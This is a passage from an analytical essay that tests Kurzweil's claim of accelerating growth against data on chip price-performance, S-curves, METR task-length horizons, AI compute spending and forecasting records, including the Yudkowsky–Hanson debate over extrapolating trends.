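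Thermodynamics limits chips because erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The 2023 chip uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each simple calculation. If a calculation erases a thousand bits, which is only a round guess, engineers could cut the energy about 60,000-fold before reaching this limit. Computers that erased almost nothing could in principle use even less.

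Sandberg cites the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information an object of a given size and energy can contain. The bound allows about 10⁴³ bits for the object in the table, so almost any other limit would restrict memory first.

Any of several practical limits could stop progress far below the physical bounds until engineers found a different approach. Ord lists the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, and shortages of data on skills that people cannot easily put into words.

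Beyond the solar system, the speed of light, c, limits growth. A civilisation can reach a volume of at most 4πc³t³/3 in time t. That volume grows at a relative rate of 3/t, which is 3 percent a year after a century of expansion and 0.3 percent after a thousand years, so exponential growth in the use of matter or energy cannot continue indefinitely. Sandberg notes that it is less obvious whether knowledge or culture has a similar limit, since their value need not depend on how much matter they use.

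The number of years left depends on how long each doubling takes as well as on the number of doublings. At 30 percent growth a year, energy use would reach the Sun's total output after a little over a century. If it could double every month, it would get there in less than four years. But factories, power stations and spacecraft take time to build, so construction time would slow growth long before the Sun's output did.

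## Whether the trend carries over to computers and AI

How soon engineers approach those ceilings depends on how long each doubling takes. Kurzweil expects doublings to keep getting quicker because he thinks a single law governs evolution and technology. To forecast computers with such a law, we would first need evidence for it from biology alone, and a quantity that can be measured in both cells and chips and follows the same kind of curve in both. Functional DNA comes closest to a usable measure, but its doubling time has not steadily shortened. We also can't infer how fast computers should get cheaper from a doubling time of about 340 million years.

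A more cautious argument is that evolution and technology share a mechanism, in which existing products help to make new ones. This feedback produces the same growth curve in both only if it is equally strong in both. In the growth equation, its strength φ is about 1 for functional DNA on Sharov's line, −9.5 for the fitness of Lenski's bacteria and −2.1 for American productivity. These numbers describe different things, but they are too far apart to estimate φ for computing from φ for genomes. Researchers have to measure it in computing directly, which makes the biological figure unnecessary.

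The safest argument uses evolution only to show that intelligence is achievable. Natural selection built a 20-watt brain without foresight, so such a thing is physically possible. This argument doesn't depend on a growth curve, but it also can't be used to predict when engineers will achieve the same thing. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that superhuman AI was compatible with the known laws of physics, but guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight had looked fifty years away or impossible both a century before it happened and five years before. AI has since advanced much faster than Aaronson guessed, but Yudkowsky's argument didn't depend on that, because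 he claimed only that the timing was hard to predict.

### Designers, customers and factories

Engineers work much faster than natural selection. Yudkowsky calculates that a mutation with a 3 percent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a sexually reproducing population of 100,000. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. Engineers can also abandon a design, as when they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors, while evolution can only modify existing bodies.

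Customers give computing a direction that evolution lacks, because they have wanted more calculations for their money for over a century. Natural selection favors leaving offspring, which sometimes takes a larger brain and sometimes a smaller one. A long rise in calculations per dollar is a driven trend in McShea's sense, and its driver is well known, so explaining it doesn't require a general law of complexity.

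Computers also depend on human industry. A bacterium copies itself using materials around it, while a chip needs a factory, a power station and someone willing to pay for both. Shortages can limit the growth of either, but chip production also depends on investors expecting a profit. If they lost interest, the number of chips would stop growing even if engineers still knew how to improve them.

The first two differences suggest that technology should advance faster than evolution did, but the third means it could stall in a way that evolution could not. Because of all three, the dates of life's major steps are a poor guide to how computing will progress over the next decade.

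### Extending a curve or modelling its causes

Yudkowsky argues that no "single Grand Growth Rule" covers all the processes people cite in this debate. In computer chess, for example, each time computing power is multiplied by the same factor, a program gains only a roughly constant number of rating points. Better algorithms helped more. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, performed 11.8 billion operations per second and had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion operations per second. At Intel, the power of the chips grew faster than spending on their development. Yudkowsky thinks all these curves are informative because each shows how results respond to a different kind of effort, and that choosing one as the pattern for AI would waste the information in the others.

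He therefore wants a model of causes. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. On average, each neutron in the pile led to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the same figure had applied to the prompt neutrons alone, which come out immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this from the physics and could not have learned it by extending the graph of earlier readings.

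Yudkowsky once raised a similar point with Kurzweil, whose chart of computing power continued smoothly from machines as powerful as one brain to machines a billion times as powerful. He asked why the pace would stay on trend once minds that much more powerful were designing the chips. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil, who was answering on the spot, said that superintelligent machines would be what kept the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks this gets the causes backwards, since chips improve because engineers work on them, and faster engineers should improve them faster. If the engineers ran on the computers they were improving, speed would become infinite after 36 months, by the same arithmetic as in Solomonoff's model. Yudkowsky does not believe that figure, but he does think progress would be faster than the old trend.

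Economists call this kind of objection the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. A statistical pattern is reliable only while the behaviour that produces it stays the same. In the 1970s, for example, the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment broke down when the American central bank tried to exploit it, because employers and workers came to expect inflation.

The case for trusting long-run trends starts with experiments showing that people who imagine the details of a project usually expect to finish too early, and do better if they ask how long similar projects took. Hanson therefore prefers to forecast from the record of past economic transitions. He also argues that people should test a new concept on familiar cases before applying it to remote ones. Chip output is easy to count, but nobody has directly measured how "difficult" the next chip is, and a modeller can pick a difficulty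 curve that produces either an explosion or a standstill.

Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. But he argues that comparison with past cases works only when the new case resembles them, and people who compare AI with the past cannot agree on what it resembles. Kurzweil compares it to the history of computing, Hanson to farming and industry, and someone else to prophecies of a new world, which have never come true.

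Hanson's method is better for predicting next year's chip prices, since the causes will hardly change. But Yudkowsky's objection seems decisive for the step from cells to chips, or from human researchers to automated ones, because there the causes themselves change. His alternative, however, predicts only the direction of change. Estimates of r for AI software range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the speed is still very uncertain.

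### A century of cheaper computing

Computing is the fairest test of Kurzweil's law, because he chose it himself and the quantity has a unit. He plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. They used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The points curved upward even on a logarithmic scale, so growth was accelerating in the strict sense. Kurzweil fitted this formula:

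calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

It implies a doubling time of about 14 months in 2001 and 11 months in 2023.

Later measurements do not show the doubling time continuing to fall. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found in 2017 that the cheapest hardware was taking 10 to 16 years to become ten times cheaper. For about 25 years before that, it had taken four years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, studied 470 graphics processors, the kind of chip most AI developers use, in *Trends in GPU price performance*. Its *Chip performance per dollar* gives the latest figure for AI chips, an improvement of 49 percent a year. The table converts all of these to doubling times.

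| Data | Period | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's machines | 1910–1950 | 3 |
| Kurzweil's machines | 1950–1966 | 2 |
| Kurzweil's machines | around 2001 | 1 |
| AI Impacts, cheapest hardware | around 2011–2017 | 3.0–4.8 |
| Epoch AI, graphics processors | 2006–2021 | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, AI chips | recent years | 1.7 |

The rows measure slightly different things. Kurzweil priced whole computers, while Epoch AI's last figure covers only AI chips, which may have improved faster than computers in general. But all the later doubling times are longer than the one year Kurzweil reported for 2001, and longer still than the 11 months his formula predicts.

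Kurzweil's best-known hardware forecast was that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain. The most cost-effective chip that Epoch AI mentions, Google's TPU v6e, performs 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, or 3.6 × 10¹⁵ for $1,000. Even if every bit-operation counts as a full calculation, that is less than a fifth of the forecast. If a calculation with eight-bit numbers counts as eight bit-operations, the forecast is about 44 times too high, and closing the gap would take nine or ten years if performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year.

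*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extends Kurzweil's chart to 2023 and concludes that the trend has continued essentially unabated. The disagreement is partly about the chart's scale. Kurzweil's formula covers 21 orders of magnitude between 1900 and 2023, so a 44-fold shortfall takes up only 8 percent of the chart's height. The long rise is real and impressive, but it is hard to see on such a chart any shortening of the doubling time, which would distinguish Kurzweil's law from an ordinary exponential.

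Kurzweil's model gives a shrinking doubling time only because it assumes that spending on computing grows exponentially. If he is right, even the acceleration before 2001 happened because society put more and more money into computing. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may also have adjusted its research budget to keep up with the pace the industry expected, in which case the smooth trend would partly reflect business planning.

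### Whether every exponential becomes an S-curve

Modis, who expects every exponential to turn out to be an S-curve, tries to calculate when the difference should show. Suppose a logistic curve has reached a share p of its ceiling. The exponential that it resembled at the start would by then be higher by

p / (1 − p)

When logistic growth has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 1 percent higher. The gap is 15 percent when growth reaches 13 percent of the ceiling, and at the halfway point the exponential is twice as high. Modis thinks most people would notice a 15 percent gap, so the curves visibly separate at about 13 percent of the ceiling.

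It follows that a process still growing exponentially has at least a sevenfold increase left. Modis draws a much stronger conclusion, that it has only about a sevenfold to fourteenfold increase left and therefore cannot lead to anything like a singularity. He assumes that a process starts to affect society seriously at about 7 to 13 percent of its ceiling, and supports this with American oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip. The transistor example is circular, because he constrained the curve to level off by the late 2020s. Intel's Poulson chip of 2012 had about 3 billion transistors, and Modis allowed for growth of at most eightfold, to about 25 billion. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip sold since 2022, has 80 billion, although it is a different kind of chip from the ones he plotted.

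The split is also harder to see than the 13 percent figure suggests. A forecaster does not know the original exponential and has to fit one to the same data, which hides part of the bend. In Modis's oil example, an exponential fitted as well as the S-curve until 1951, when production had reached about 20 percent of the expected total. A ceiling can also move. American oil output passed its 1970 peak in 2018, after drillers adopted hydraulic fracturing.

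Kurzweil relies on this kind of replacement. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes.

Modis answers that a chain of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until they had found them all. Italy built its railways in three waves. He also proposes using the lifetimes of technologies to estimate how far a chain has progressed. In his construction, technologies near the middle of the large curve last longer than those towards either end. A lifetime 41 percent as long as the longest corresponds to either 20 or 80 percent of the final ceiling.

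The same lifetime occurs on both sides of the middle, so the method works only if the observer knows that the middle has passed. Modis applied it to Microsoft Windows, taking Windows XP, then the longest-lived version, as the middle. He concluded that Windows technology would be 69 to 80 percent exhausted by about 2012. But Windows 10 lasted more than six years before its successor appeared, longer than XP had, so by the same rule the middle had not yet come by 2012.

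Modis is right that a cascade must end somewhere, and Kurzweil agrees, since he accepts physical bounds on computation. They disagree about how high the limit is. Past replacements and the shape of the curve so far cannot show where it is, but physics and engineering can at least show which limits come first.

### Task length and the search for a hyperbola

AI progress is harder to measure than chip speed because doubling a test score has no clear meaning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gets around this by measuring the length of tasks the systems can complete. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that relates an AI system's chance of success to that time. The system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The tasks mostly involve software.

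METR first reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes a 2026 update that added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and found much faster growth since 2024. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes the updated data and estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months (95 percent interval 3.7 to 5.1). This drop from about seven months to about four means that the growth rate itself has increased, which is acceleration in the strict sense.

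One fall in the doubling time does not show that it will keep shrinking. The full record has a kink at about the point where the newer data begin, which fits a single change of pace better than a smooth curve. According to the same post about METR's update, growth should slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers spend a sizeable part of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The computing power used for a new method can grow very fast while it is a small share of the budget, but it cannot keep growing that fast once the share is large. No slowdown was obvious by November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2, an AI model from Anthropic, scored 174 on Epoch AI's capability index. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, this was above the level that an earlier trend for reasoning models predicted.

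Some people think that the horizons follow a hyperbola. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* proposed

H = C / (T − t)^q

where H is the horizon, T is the date at which it becomes infinite and q sets how abruptly it rises. With q equal to 1, this is the kind of hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960. The formula seemed to fit better than an exponential, but the comparison was unfair. It fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, which let the exponential miss the largest values by more. With both curves fitted to the horizons, the exponential has about half the squared error of a hyperbola with q equal to 2, and the author of the proposal accepted the correction.

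The updated data have not settled the matter. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four possible trajectories that fit the past data about equally well but give very different forecasts. The table shows when each trajectory predicts that AI systems will succeed half the time at tasks of a given length.

| Shape of the trend | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
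| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law, which can speed up or slow down | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Steadily accelerating | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The reanalysis also fitted a curve with a singularity. The estimated date of the singularity barely differed from the date assumed at the start, so the data contain almost no information about when it would occur.

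Better data may be slow to arrive, because the best AI systems now complete most of the tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), this also makes the results more sensitive to choices in the analysis. One correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent and older ones by less. If horizons had doubled six times in two years, lowering the final horizon by 20 percent would lengthen the doubling time only from 4 months to about 4.2. The longest tasks are a bigger worry, because only about 5 of the 30 longest have times from people who completed them and the rest are estimates, according to a comment under the reanalysis by a statistician who works with METR.

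The definition matters even more than these errors. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon by the longest tasks on which an AI system is more reliable than human experts, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. But it becomes infinite once AI systems are more reliable than the experts at every task length, even if the systems have improved at a steady pace. A singularity in this measure is the date when AI overtakes the experts, which would be important but would not mean that progress had become infinitely fast. In *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one participant expects exponential growth until the last few doublings, which is roughly what this definition would produce.

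### Cheaper answers and better experiments

Prices are another way to measure AI progress. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell 13-fold a year, about six times the rate for computing. The longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives the fall as about 47 percent a quarter since 2023.

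That is a halving time of a little over three months, which is very fast, but an average rate over a few years is not evidence that the rate is rising. The comparison with computing also shows that cheaper chips account for only a small part of the fall, so most of it must come from better models and better ways of running them.

The most relevant question for Kurzweil's feedback is whether AI speeds up AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) used eight open-ended research tasks to test how well AI systems choose experiments. The systems designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

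This matters because limited computing power for experiments is one of the obstacles to faster AI research. If an AI system needs half as many calculations to reach the same finding, the same chips produce twice as much research. Eight tasks and less than a year of data are little evidence for a trend, and a constant doubling time of three months means exponential growth but not a rising growth rate. Still, a machine that chooses experiments better than experts do is much closer to the feedback Kurzweil describes than anything in the fossil record.

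### Growth that depends on spending

The number of AI chips in use has also grown quickly, but the growth rate has fallen. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush to buy chips. The doubling time for these additions rose from under five months to nine. There are hints of further slowing, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and notes that buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

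New chips also do more useful work than their raw speed suggests. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold.

If chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year for additions of computing power to grow 2.5-fold. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown faster, by about fivefold a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI. Cheaper chips account for about a quarter of that growth on a logarithmic scale, and larger budgets and longer training runs have to account for the rest.

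Budgets cannot rise like this for long unless revenue rises too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to build faster.

Spending on coding agents at OpenAI is rising faster than any of these. Epoch AI calculates that the company's researchers have recently doubled their use of agents about every month, valued at the prices outside customers pay. At that pace, the bill would rise about 4,000-fold in a year, so the doubling time will have to lengthen soon. The growth shows that AI researchers rely more and more on AI, but their output could be growing much more slowly than their use of agents.

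| Measure | Current doubling time | Has the doubling time shortened? | Does growth depend on rising spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.7 years | No, it was about 1 year in 2001 | Partly, through research budgets |
| New AI computing capacity | 9 months | No, it was under 5 months in 2023 | Yes |
| Computing power for training leading models | 5 months | No sign of it since 2020 | Yes, for the larger part |
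| Length of tasks that AI completes | about 4 months | Yes, from about 7 months | Partly |
| AI performance per dollar on fixed tests | about 3 months | Not shown | Partly, through research budgets |
| Efficiency in choosing experiments | about 3 months | Not shown | Unclear |

Only task length shows strict acceleration, and it accelerated while developers were multiplying the computing power they used for training. Nobody has established how much of the acceleration would have happened if that computing power had stayed constant.

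### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of AI made in the last two years have mostly been too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Members of the public and superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most people's, but he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, and AI systems reached 94 percent by September.

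Even steady exponential growth would surprise many forecasters. If a quantity doubles every seven months and a forecaster expects next year's increase to equal this year's, the quantity will be almost twice the forecast by the end of next year. Test scores are also a poor guide to acceleration because they cannot pass 100 percent. They tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer questions are left to improve on, whatever happens to the systems' underlying ability.

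A forecast that allowed for exponential growth and still proved too low would be better evidence of acceleration. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, describes one. When the researcher made the forecasts, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the 2019–2025 trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month later, the forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. This fits the shorter doubling time in METR's updated data, but it is not independent evidence, because both come from the same series of tests.

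Fast progress on tests need not produce equally fast change elsewhere. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will mostly arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* supports this view, reporting that none of six AI models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees on real tasks from its work, even though two of the six lead its capability index.

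Todd mostly scored forecasts of capability and sales, so his evidence does not contradict theirs. But $100 billion in annualised revenue means many organisations have already changed what they buy, which counts against using the slowness of institutions to predict exact timing. Productivity figures would be a better test of how much their work has changed.

### A law or several causes

If these figures followed a law drawn from evolution, their doubling times should all be shrinking. AI systems have improved at long tasks at a growing rate, but the growth of new computing capacity has slowed, and chips have taken longer to halve in price than they did around 2001. Kurzweil can explain a speed-up as the effect of the law and a slowdown as a pause before the next technology takes over, but if the law is compatible with both results, neither confirms it.

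Each trend also has causes that can be studied without reference to evolution. New computing capacity grew sixfold in 2023 because companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT. Training grew because developers raised their budgets, and the price of a given test score fell mostly because they improved their models. AI does show the feedback that Kurzweil describes in some tasks, such as choosing experiments, but the evidence comes from recent tests of AI systems and doesn't depend on whether complexity rose in the history of life.

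A period of flat spending would distinguish these explanations better than more years of rising spending. Under Kurzweil's equations, computing would keep improving with a constant doubling time, because existing knowledge would still help produce more. If ideas get harder to find as quickly as they have in the American economy, and people still do the research, the doubling time would get longer. It would get shorter only if AI systems were improving their own research fast enough to make up for the lack of spending growth and the harder problems.
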